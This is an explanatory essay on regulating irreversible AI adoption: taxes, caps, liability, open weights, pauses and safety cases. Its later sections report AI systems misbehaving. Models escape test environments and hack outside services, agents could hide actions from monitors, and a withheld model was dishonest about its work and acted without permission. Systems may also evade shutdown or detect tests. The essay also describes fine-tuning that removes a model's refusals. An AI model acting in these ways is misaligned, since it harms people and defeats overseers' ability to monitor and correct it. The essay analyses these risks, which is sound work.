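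A tax can correct this if it equals the expected damage that each firm ignores. In the example with 2.6 percent growth, a firm that counts damage of only twice its output expects to lose 18 and gain 20, so it switches. If the true damage is four times its output, a tax of about 23 a year makes it wait. The tax should be higher in industries where switching back is harder and firms ignore more of the damage. The tax eventually falls to zero if people learn about the danger quickly enough.

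To set such a tax, a government has to know the possible damage in each industry. A single tax for all industries is simpler, but it delays everyone without changing who goes first. That order can be wrong, since a social media company may profit from disinformation that is disastrous for democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore also consider a regulatory sandbox, which lets low-damage industries adopt the new technology freely and bars the others from it until a set date. They show that some sandbox always improves on leaving firms alone, and that combining it with a tax works better than either by itself.

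### Learning that requires use

In the example with 2.6 percent growth, nobody uses the new technology for the first 18 years, yet the probability of a disaster falls from 20 to 9 percent. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn equally fast whether every industry uses the technology or none does. They justify this simplification by noting that people can recognize many possible misuses before a technology is widespread. If nobody learned anything during those years, the probability would stay at 20 percent and the first industry would switch in year 37, unless somebody switched earlier to learn about the risk.

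In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, the economist Joshua Gans (2024) studies the case where people have to use AI to find out whether it is harmful. His model has two periods. In the first, a planner chooses how widely to adopt AI, a share x between 0 and 1. If AI is harmful, she discovers this before the second period with probability x, so wider use makes discovery more likely. Freeman raised the same point about developing wild land.

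Suppose that full adoption brings a benefit of b = 1 in each period and does damage of h = 4 if AI is harmful, and that a gain next period is worth d = 0.9 times the same gain today. Without learning, the planner should adopt AI if the probability of harm, μ, is below 25 percent. If she can learn by using AI and can undo the adoption, she should adopt it fully as long as μ is below about 39 percent. With μ = 0.35, she loses 0.4 on average in the first period. But she also has a 65 percent chance of finding out that AI is safe and gaining 1 in the second period, and that chance is worth 0.585 today.

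If she cannot undo the adoption, only the part of the economy that has not yet adopted AI can benefit from a warning. The value of what she learns is then

dμ(h − b) × x(1 − x)

This is the probability that AI is harmful and she discovers it, μx, multiplied by the net damage avoided in the rest of the economy, (1 − x)(h − b), and discounted. It is largest when x is one half. With no adoption she learns nothing, and with full adoption she has nothing left to protect. When the best choice is to adopt partially, the share is

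x = ½ + (b − μh)/(2dμ(h − b))

The last column of the table shows what she should do if research away from the market has a 50% chance of finding harm that exists, no matter how many people use AI. Gans calls this lab learning.

| Probability that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning by use, can undo | Learning by use, cannot undo | Lab learning, cannot undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Adopt fully | Adopt fully | Adopt fully | Adopt fully |
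| 20% | Adopt fully | Adopt fully | Adopt 69% | Wait |
| 28% | Do not adopt | Adopt fully | Adopt 42% | Wait |
| 35% | Do not adopt | Adopt fully | Do not adopt | Wait |
| 45% | Do not adopt | Do not adopt | Do not adopt | Wait |

These figures come from solving his equations directly, because two of the formulas in his draft of January 2024 contain slips.

At 20 percent, the planner would adopt AI fully if she expected to learn nothing. Because she cannot undo adoption, the chance to learn makes her adopt less, and if laboratories can do the learning, she does not adopt at all. At 28 percent, learning by use instead leads her to start adopting a technology she would otherwise reject, because she might find that it is safe. Above about 28.5 percent, this experiment is no longer worthwhile.

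Gans argues that laboratories are better at finding the direct effects of a technology than at finding how people will change their behavior in response. A new social media algorithm may look harmless at first but change how people behave after a wide release. He also points out that preparing to limit damage can reduce the value of learning. If a government has already paid for retraining, job losses from AI do less harm, so the government gains less from an early warning.

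The planner needs an experiment as large as 42 percent of the economy because the chance of discovering harm rises only in proportion to use. If a trial on 1 percent of users revealed most dangers, she could learn nearly as much with far less risk, and there would be little difference between learning by use and learning in the lab.

### Testing on some of the users

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a developer that can test an AI system on a limited number of people before releasing it to everyone. In this model, a small test can be very informative. Suppose a million people might use the system and a test on 100,000 of them would certainly reveal its dangers. The probability that a smaller test reveals them is the square root of its size divided by 100,000, so a test on 25,000 people, a quarter of that number, has a 50% chance.

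Each extra tester does society more harm than good on average. Otherwise, the government could simply allow the release. But the test may allow a safe release later, and that possibility has value for each of the million possible users. If this value per user is a tenth of the net harm per tester, the best test includes 25,000 people. The developer will prefer a larger test because it ignores most of the harm to others and expects less harm. If it puts the ratio at 0.15 instead of 0.1, it will include about 56,000 people. A larger test exposes more people to a system that the developer has not shown to be safe, even if the developer calls the test cautious.

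Guerreiro and colleagues cite the example of Project Glasswing, which the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model to a restricted group to learn about the model's risks before a wider release.

A limited test works because the developer can withdraw the system if the result is bad. Guerreiro and colleagues treat irreversible release as a special case in which the second period has no weight. The government should then skip testing and allow a release only if its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm. But a developer may be unable to withdraw a system from the first 25,000 people and still be able to keep it from everyone else. A small irreversible test is then worthwhile whenever its results could change the decision about whether to release the system more widely.

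### A cap that changes with the evidence

In practice, people learn about AI both by using it and by waiting. For this case, Koh and Sanguanmoo propose a speed limit, which caps how far a firm may expand by each date. The regulator could instead tax expansion or pay the firm to slow down.

By the first theorem, the regulator gets her best guaranteed result by working out how fast she would expand the technology if she ran it herself with only her own information, including how she would respond to news, and using that plan as the firm's cap. No system of taxes, payments and limits guarantees her more, however the firm learns. This also holds when she doesn't know how much the firm cares about harm, as long as it tends to give more weight to large gains and less to losses than society does.

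The regulator cannot guarantee a better outcome than her own plan would achieve, because the firm may know nothing that she doesn't. If the firm does know more and stops adopting AI before it reaches the cap, she loses nothing. The firm cares less about harm than she does, so any danger serious enough to stop it would have stopped her too.

The second theorem shows that if the technology can take only a finite number of sizes, the cap is the only rule that provides this guarantee and that the regulator would never have reason to abandon partway. If she also rewarded the firm for expanding all the way to the cap, the guarantee might be the same. But once expansion was under way, she would do better to stop the rewards, because without them the firm would sometimes stop early for a good reason. A regulator who cannot commit to a rule in advance therefore does best with the cap alone.

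Koh and Sanguanmoo add that delay can give people time to make a technology safer, such as through vaccines or safety research. They model this by letting a harmful technology become safe at some rate, which is lower when the technology is widespread. This can make the regulator's own plan slower or faster than before, but a cap based on that plan is still the best rule.

The cap requires less information about firms than Acemoglu and Lensman's taxes do, but the regulator still has to make her own plan. Koh and Sanguanmoo do not say where the limits for a real technology should be, who should set them or how to enforce them.

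The model also has only one firm, so it leaves out races between companies or countries, in which a cap in one place may move the technology to another. In the model, the technology is either good at every scale or bad at every scale, though many real technologies are useful in moderation. The regulator in the model can always see how far the firm has expanded and stop it at the cap. A cap does not speed up a firm that is more cautious than society, perhaps because it fears for its reputation.

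### Why paying for harm afterwards may not be enough

A government could instead let firms release what they like and make them pay for any harm. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) gives four considerations for choosing between liability and safety rules set in advance. Liability works well when firms know more about the risks than regulators do, and it is cheaper to run because courts act only after something has gone wrong. It works badly when a firm could not pay for all the harm it might cause, or when victims are unlikely to sue successfully.

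A firm that would have to pay $10 million for irreversibly ruining people's lives has as much reason to be careful as one that would have to pay $10 million for burning down a warehouse. The warehouse owner can rebuild with the money, but a person whose medical history has become public cannot make it private again. When money cannot repair the harm, liability protects people only if the threat of paying makes firms careful beforehand.

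The firm with the customer records shows how weak that threat can be. Suppose that it gains $30,000 from the conversion, as before, and that there is a 10 percent chance of a fault in the instructions. The fault would now do $10 million of damage to the customers. The law makes the firm liable for all of it, but the firm owns only $100,000.

| | Firm that can pay 10,000 | Firm that can pay only 100 |
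|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding the fault, b | 99.9% | 90.9% |
| Spending on thinking | 5.9 | 1.5 |
| Expected damage to the customers | 1.0 | 90.9 |
| What the firm expects to pay in compensation | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Expected gain to the firm | 23.1 | 27.6 |
| Expected gain to the firm and customers together | 23.1 | −62.4 |

The firm that owns only 100 spends $4,400 less on thinking and leaves its customers with an expected loss of about $91,000. It also has no reason to turn down the job, even though the job is harmful overall. A stricter law would not help, because the firm already stands to lose everything it owns. Compulsory insurance could help, since an insurer that would have to pay for the full damage has a reason to charge careless firms more. But Guerreiro and colleagues note that major insurers have recently tried to exclude AI from corporate policies.

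A developer that can pay for harm may still underestimate the risk. If it thinks harm is a tenth as likely as it is, it also expects to pay a tenth of the compensation. Guerreiro and colleagues show that liability leads developers to make the right decisions when they share society's view of the risks and can pay in full, but not otherwise. Taxing expected harm in advance only partly solves the payment problem. If the tax cannot exceed what the developer earns in the same period, it still leads to the right decision about full release after a test, but not to the right size of first release. To set the tax correctly, the government would also have to know what each developer believes, and developers could lower their tax by pretending to be more worried than they are. Guerreiro and colleagues propose limiting the first release to a test of the right size, then having the regulator approve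 or forbid full release. This works even if the regulator does not know what developers believe.

It requires a regulator who judges the risks correctly, since the model measures welfare by society's beliefs. The recommendation has also changed. An earlier version, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023), found that neither approval nor compulsory testing was enough by itself, and that testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome.

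Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, views liability more favorably. He models two competing technologies that may each be harmful. A ban stops people from using a technology whose benefits might have outweighed its harm after further research. Liability lets the research continue and, unlike a tax on known harm, makes firms consider harms that nobody has confirmed yet. But firms in this model can switch technologies in every period at no cost, and the harm per unit of output is at most twice the value of a single improvement. The case for liability is much weaker when firms cannot switch back or when the damage would bankrupt them.

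### Rules in force in late 2026

Guerreiro and colleagues contrast Europe, which has chosen bans and testing before release, with the United States, which relies more on existing liability law after harm occurs. The main rules mix the two approaches more than this contrast suggests.

| Rule | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, prohibited uses (since February 2025) | Bans some uses, such as social scoring | Fines |
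| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (since August 2025) | Developers of the most capable models must test them and reduce serious risks | Developers must report serious incidents |
| California's law on frontier AI (since January 2026) | Large developers must publish their safety plans and a report on each new model | Developers must report critical incidents |
| China's rules on generative AI (since August 2023) | Services able to influence public opinion need a security assessment and must register | Providers must deal with illegal content |
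| US negligence and product liability law | Nothing directly | Compensation for victims |

The EU AI Act also sets duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and running critical infrastructure, which providers must meet before they sell a system. These duties come closest to Acemoglu and Lensman's proposal to hold back the industries where the technology could do the most damage. Their paper cites an early draft of the Act as an example of this approach. An amendment has postponed the duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

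China's rules come closest to requiring approval before release, though they are mainly about content. In the EU and California, a developer of a general-purpose model must assess it or publish information about it, but does not need a regulator's permission to release it. If a release goes badly, the authorities can fine the developer or order a withdrawal. Withdrawal helps only if the developer still controls the model and has not published its weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. None of the rules in the table limits how quickly a developer may add users.

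## AI decisions that may allow no second attempt

Taxes, caps and fines work best while somebody can still change or withdraw an AI system. Developers also count on being able to change their systems, because nobody can describe in advance everything a system should and should not do. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare alignment, the task of getting an AI system to do what people want, to writing a contract. In reinforcement learning, the reward function, a formula that scores what the system does, serves as the contract. OpenAI once rewarded a program for scoring points in a boat-racing video game, and the program learned to circle around targets without finishing the race.

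Reward functions leave cases out for much the same reasons as contracts. Designers fail to think of a case, decide that looking for more would take too much effort, or want something that no known training method can teach. Some gaps are deliberate. Two firms may leave a contract incomplete because they expect to renegotiate once they know more, and a developer may start with a rough reward function because it expects to retrain the system. If retraining costs little, then under Tirole's condition for efficiency, T′(b) = p·a, it is efficient to do little thinking beforehand.

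The argument depends on people still being able to retrain a system or shut it down. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider a future AI system that protects its original reward function by withholding information from the people who might rewrite it or by evading shutdown. People might then have to buy the system out, as the firm in Tirole's model pays the contractor to agree to a change. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call these ideas speculative, since nobody knows how such systems will develop, or whether they will. They see some hope in a system that is unsure of its goal and treats human corrections as information about it, though the supporting results are mostly theoretical.

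When a contractor extracts a hold-up payment, the money goes to someone who benefits from it, so Tirole counts effort spent avoiding the payment as waste. If an AI system uses up a company's money pursuing a goal that nobody wants, the money is lost, and effort spent preventing this is not rent-seeking.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also draw on a 1997 model by Philippe Aghion and Tirole, which separates the right to make a decision from the capacity to make it in practice. A developer has the right to shut down its system, but it can use that right only if it knows something is wrong. In October 2026, METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, reported a flaw that agents inside OpenAI could have used to hide hundreds of actions from its monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told them it had patched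 every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

People cope with incomplete contracts partly because law, custom and conscience fill the gaps. Someone hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in the way, although the contract doesn't mention vases. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no such guidance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suspect that any lasting solution will require AI systems to consult such outside rules, which would also let a robot work out when breaking the vase is acceptable, for example because the boxes hold urgently needed medical equipment. Designers of such a system would need to foresee less, but nobody has shown how to build one that consults these rules reliably.

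### Publishing a model's weights

A company that runs a model on its own computers can retrain it, restrict it or switch it off. Once the company publishes the model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, and the company cannot change or recall those copies.

OpenAI published the weights of two models called gpt-oss in August 2025. Earlier open-weight releases had usually come with tests of whether the model refuses dangerous requests. Those tests reveal little about what an attacker could do by training the model further, so Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried such training themselves in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imagined a skilled attacker who had millions of dollars to spend on computing and could keep training gpt-oss, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

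The researchers began by rewarding the larger model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to almost zero, while its scores on general tests held up. They then trained it to do as well as possible in biology, using web browsing and specialist data, and in computer hacking, using 264 practice puzzles. One of their comparisons was with o3, an OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" level of risk. In biology, High means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

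| Test | Result after the extra training |
|---|---|
| Long-answer questions about creating biological threats | Above the experts' score of about 20 percent (the released model scores zero because it refuses to answer) |
| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Below the experts |
| Four biology tests, compared with o3 | One point better on one test, worse on the other three |
| Four biology tests by SecureBio, an outside organization | About level with o3, and 3 to 5 points above the Chinese open model DeepSeek R1 with web browsing |
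| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Slightly better than before, but within the margin of error and below o3 |
| Five simulated computer networks | No success by any model without hints |

An attacker can also try again after failing. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional puzzles. That may be practical for someone searching a private copy of a program for weaknesses, but someone attacking a live system would probably get caught.

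OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach High even after this training, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The company also asked whether the release would give people much they did not already have. On most of the biology tests, some other open model already scored at or near the same level.

Wallace and colleagues list several reasons their tests could have understated the risk from gpt-oss. Their training data was fairly small and had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They used simple tools, although other researchers had got better results by splitting a task among several agents. They also did not put back the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's original training data. On the other hand, they did not give the competing models the same malicious training,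 so they probably overstated how much risk gpt-oss added.

Before gpt-oss existed, the outside critic Zvi Mowshowitz raised a more general objection in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. He argued that no small team, however skilled, can get everything out of a model that the whole internet will once it has the model. A developer should therefore set its limits lower than its own tests suggest.

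The size of this gap matters a great deal when a step cannot be corrected. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5 percent chance that somebody could make its model dangerous. If its tests would reveal the danger four times in five, a clean result cuts the chance to 1.0 percent, and the release is worthwhile as long as the loss is less than 96 times the gain. If the tests would reveal it only half the time, the chance is 2.6 percent and the limit falls to 39 times the gain. The developer has to guess which detection rate is right.

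The weights also stay in circulation while attack methods improve. Tests in 2025 could measure only what an attacker could do with that year's methods, and somebody may apply the methods of 2028 to the same weights. A developer could learn some of what later methods make possible by offering the model over the internet first and publishing the weights a year or two later, though outsiders can't modify the model as freely without the weights.

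Comparing each release only with earlier ones can let risk build up in small steps. If every new open model is allowed to be 5 percent more capable than the best existing one, fourteen releases can roughly double the capability available to attackers, though no single developer will have made much difference. Wallace and colleagues recognize this and recommend looking at the absolute risk as well.

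### The argument that the first critical attempt must succeed

Published weights are beyond correction because the developer doesn't control the copies. Some researchers believe that a sufficiently capable AI system would be beyond correction even on its developer's own computers. Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, calls the first time anybody runs such a system the "first critical try". He and Nate Soares made the argument at greater length in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has five premises:

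- Above some level of capability, a system pursuing the wrong goal could kill everybody.
- Nobody would then be left to learn from the mistake and try again.
- Developers cannot train a system at that level by letting it fail and penalizing the failures. They have to train it where failure is survivable and hope that the good behavior carries over.
- Some faults will not appear in weaker systems. A system that has no chance of overpowering its operators may never show whether it would do so if it could.
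- Developers cannot avoid the attempt by holding back, because computing gets cheaper and somebody else will eventually make it.

Yudkowsky expects the first critical try at AI alignment to fail because new technical ideas seldom work properly the first time. For decades, most neural networks used a complicated function at each unit, until researchers found that replacing negative numbers with zero worked much better. He expects the first critical try to depend on the equivalent of the older function. But he does not claim that alignment is impossible, and thinks people might manage it if they had a century and unlimited retries. His pessimism is therefore mostly about how hard it would be to correct a failure.

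Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in 2022 in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed that the critical attempt has to succeed, but argued that researchers can learn useful things before it, for example by deliberately building faults into small models and testing which methods detect them. He thought the lack of a second chance made the problem much harder for institutions than for scientists, because nothing forces a company to solve alignment before it builds a more powerful system.

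OpenAI makes a similar case for gradual deployment. *Safety at every step* describes safety as continuing work in which the company uses feedback from real use to improve its systems. If a developer releases ten models in turn, each slightly better than the last, each failure is small enough to fix, and the developer never has to risk everything on one large improvement.

How much developers can learn from weaker AI systems before building a far more capable one depends less on the number of weaker systems than on what they can reveal. Suppose there is an even chance that the usual training methods have a flaw that would be fatal in the far more capable system. Suppose also that each weaker system has a one in five chance of revealing the flaw, unless it is a kind that never shows in weaker systems, and that developers can fix any flaw they find.

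| Number of weaker systems tried first | Chance that a fatal flaw remains if all flaws can show early | If 10% never do | If 50% never do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 41% | 45% |
| 10 | 5.4% | 9.8% | 28% |
| 30 | 0.06% | 5.1% | 25% |

Enough practice removes almost all of the danger in the second column. In the last column, the twenty attempts after the tenth hardly help, because foresight has again reached its ceiling. With a 5 percent chance of a fatal flaw remaining, going ahead is worthwhile on average only if the loss is less than 20 times the gain.

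The two sides therefore disagree about all four quantities, but not equally.

| Quantity | If there is only one attempt that counts | If weaker systems supply many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a fault, p | High, because new methods rarely work at once | Falls with each system that developers build and repair |
| Correction cost, a | No correction exists above some level of capability | Low while developers can still detect a fault and shut the system down |
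| Loss, L | Everybody's life | The same in the worst case, but much smaller for most failures |
| Chance of finding the fault beforehand, b | Limited by the faults that appear only in dangerous systems | High, because most faults appear early |

They mostly agree about the worst-case L, and Christiano accepts that nobody could correct such a failure. They disagree mainly about b, and events in 2026 gave some support to each side. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. People survived this alarming failure and learned from it, as the optimists would expect. But NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also found its models become harder to monitor as they become more capable. In its guidelines, OpenAI tells developers to track whether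 models can recognize a test, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. If a model behaves well only when it notices a test, more of the same tests will not reveal the problem.

People can also lose the chance to correct a mistake without any sudden disaster. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz replies to OpenAI that competition will push companies to remove people from decisions wherever they slow things down. Even if every system did what its user wanted, people could hand over so much authority that taking it back would be too expensive. This loss of control would resemble industries' irreversible adoption of AI, with reversal becoming more expensive a little at a time.

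### Pauses and a withheld model

In August 2026, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) attributes the pauses to the July break-in and early signs that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before deployment for models at the "High" level, and also during development for models at "Critical". The development requirement fits the idea that a system may do irreversible harm before its release.

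After the August pause, OpenAI extended its monitoring to more of its models' tool use. The monitors inspect all the text a model generates, and the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they should pause the activity. The monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the cost of the computing it covers. It limits the damage from a mistake but cannot undo what an agent has already done, which could be a lot if the agent is fast and runs for an hour before the pause.

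In September, OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of its own agents try to break out of their restricted environments. They succeeded, and some reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used and resumed training on October 1 without internet access. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

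The company found the flaws by attacking its own system, which it could have done without pausing training. The pause mattered because it kept the company's most capable models from training behind weak barriers during that work. Eleven days was apparently long enough to find and repair particular flaws, but that is weaker evidence about whether the models would try to exploit the next one.

In late September, OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview in which Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model did worse on alignment tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. It was not always honest about what it had done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI hopes to train the same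 base model again.

The decision supports both sides of the dispute about first attempts. OpenAI caught the faults before release, when fixing them meant only a delay. But the newer model was worse than GPT-6 Astra, so what the company had learned from Astra did not automatically carry over even to a close successor.

Anthropic also held back, delaying its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. Anthropic said it decided this independently of any security incidents.

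A developer that pauses alone may lose its lead to somebody less careful. Suppose a developer could build a very capable system now with a 10 percent risk of disaster, or pause and cut the risk to 5 percent. If it pauses, a rival whose system carries a 20 percent risk may get there first. The pause lowers the overall risk only if the chance of the rival getting there first is below one third. If the rival reasons in the same way, both go ahead, like the two firms that wanted the same project, although pausing together would be safer.

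On November 30, OpenAI proposed shared standards that would make such a choice easier. *People must remain in control of the future*, by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. Developers could raise the limits as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. The company would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future, in effect treating L as larger than any possible gain.

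OpenAI suggests measuring models against its proposed limits using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures, which come from its own internal code. The proposal also doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.

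### Safety cases before training

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the idea to industries where accidents can kill people, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed it for companies developing or deploying the most capable AI systems. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026) went further, proposing that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model.

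A rule can require training to stop when nobody knows whether there is a fault, and to resume only once somebody can show why the remaining risk is acceptable. Without such a rule, training continues until somebody finds a problem. Stopping is the better default when the expected loss from continuing is larger than the gain. For a run that could do little damage, or that staff can safely stop and repeat, the burden of the paperwork may outweigh its benefit.

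According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case under the proposal, and each could veto the training run. If three reviewers each had an independent 50 percent chance of noticing a serious gap, at least one would notice it 87.5 percent of the time. If they shared the same assumptions, three reviewers would be little better than one. They also work for the company that pays for any delay. To help balance this, the proposal would make managers' performance reviews depend partly on the safety case and on how they handle incidents.

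OpenAI admits that it cannot yet make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. This is close to Yudkowsky's premise that some faults first appear in more capable systems, although OpenAI draws a much less pessimistic conclusion. An engineer arguing that a reactor is safe can draw on decades of accidents and near misses, while the first safety case for a new kind of AI system has to rely on evidence from weaker systems.

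The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model. By November, as OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains, the company also required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before public release. Each move gives the model more access and makes mistakes harder to correct, so it makes sense to look harder for faults before each one.

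### What delay could cost

Stopping training is easy to reverse, but some of the consequences may not be. If advanced AI would cure fatal diseases, waiting would permanently cost some people their lives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to a risky operation for an otherwise fatal condition. Everybody alive today will die without some great medical advance, so he concludes that people may rationally accept even a high chance of catastrophe. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 445* that Bostrom reverses Yudkowsky and Soares's claim to "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

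If a person expects to live another 40 years but would live 1,000 with the help of a safe superintelligence, building it now raises her life expectancy as long as the risk that it kills her immediately is below 96 percent. She would usually do better still by waiting a few years for the risk to fall, so the question is how long to wait.

Bostrom's models include gradual progress in safety, differences in the quality of life and a preference for earlier benefits. A much simpler model shows the trade-off. Suppose the risk is 20 percent today and falls by a fixed proportion each year, and that 0.8 percent of the people now alive die each year, roughly the present rate. If a safe superintelligence is worth far more to them than anything else in their lives, waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it reduces the risk by more than it reduces the share of people who live to benefit. The last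 column also counts future generations, for whom a year's delay might lose only a millionth of what is at stake.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait, counting only people now alive | Best wait, counting future generations |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | About 410 years |
| 10% | 10 years | 94 years |
| 50% | 4 years | 17 years |

The best date for superintelligence depends heavily on whose lives count. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), in the version he posted for discussion, considers only existing people. It leaves out the view that puts reducing the risk of human extinction first, and Bostrom says that anyone choosing the best date would have to consider other important factors too. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly favoring a rush toward superintelligence, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances.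 The case for haste also weakens if ordinary medicine can extend life in other ways, because people would then lose less by waiting.

For many of the settings he tries, Bostrom recommends building the system quickly and then pausing briefly before deploying it fully. This makes sense if the risk falls slowly while the system is only an idea and quickly once researchers can examine it. In the simple model, if the risk falls 2 percent a year before the system is built and 50 percent a year afterward, the developer would build without waiting and then pause for four years. But the plan works only if researchers can study the finished system safely for as long as they need. Yudkowsky argues that they might not be able to, and a developer in a race might not choose to. Bostrom also warns that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good.

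The people deciding when to build AI may accept more risk than everyone else would want them to. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds this for selfish actors, even those who value their own survival. It also finds that risks of a few percent can be justified for humanity as a whole, and suggests that sharing safety techniques could sometimes backfire. Suppose a reckless developer will launch at any risk below 20 percent. While its system carries a 30 percent risk, it holds back and nobody is in danger. If a shared technique halved the risk to 15 percent, the developer would launch and expose everyone to that risk.
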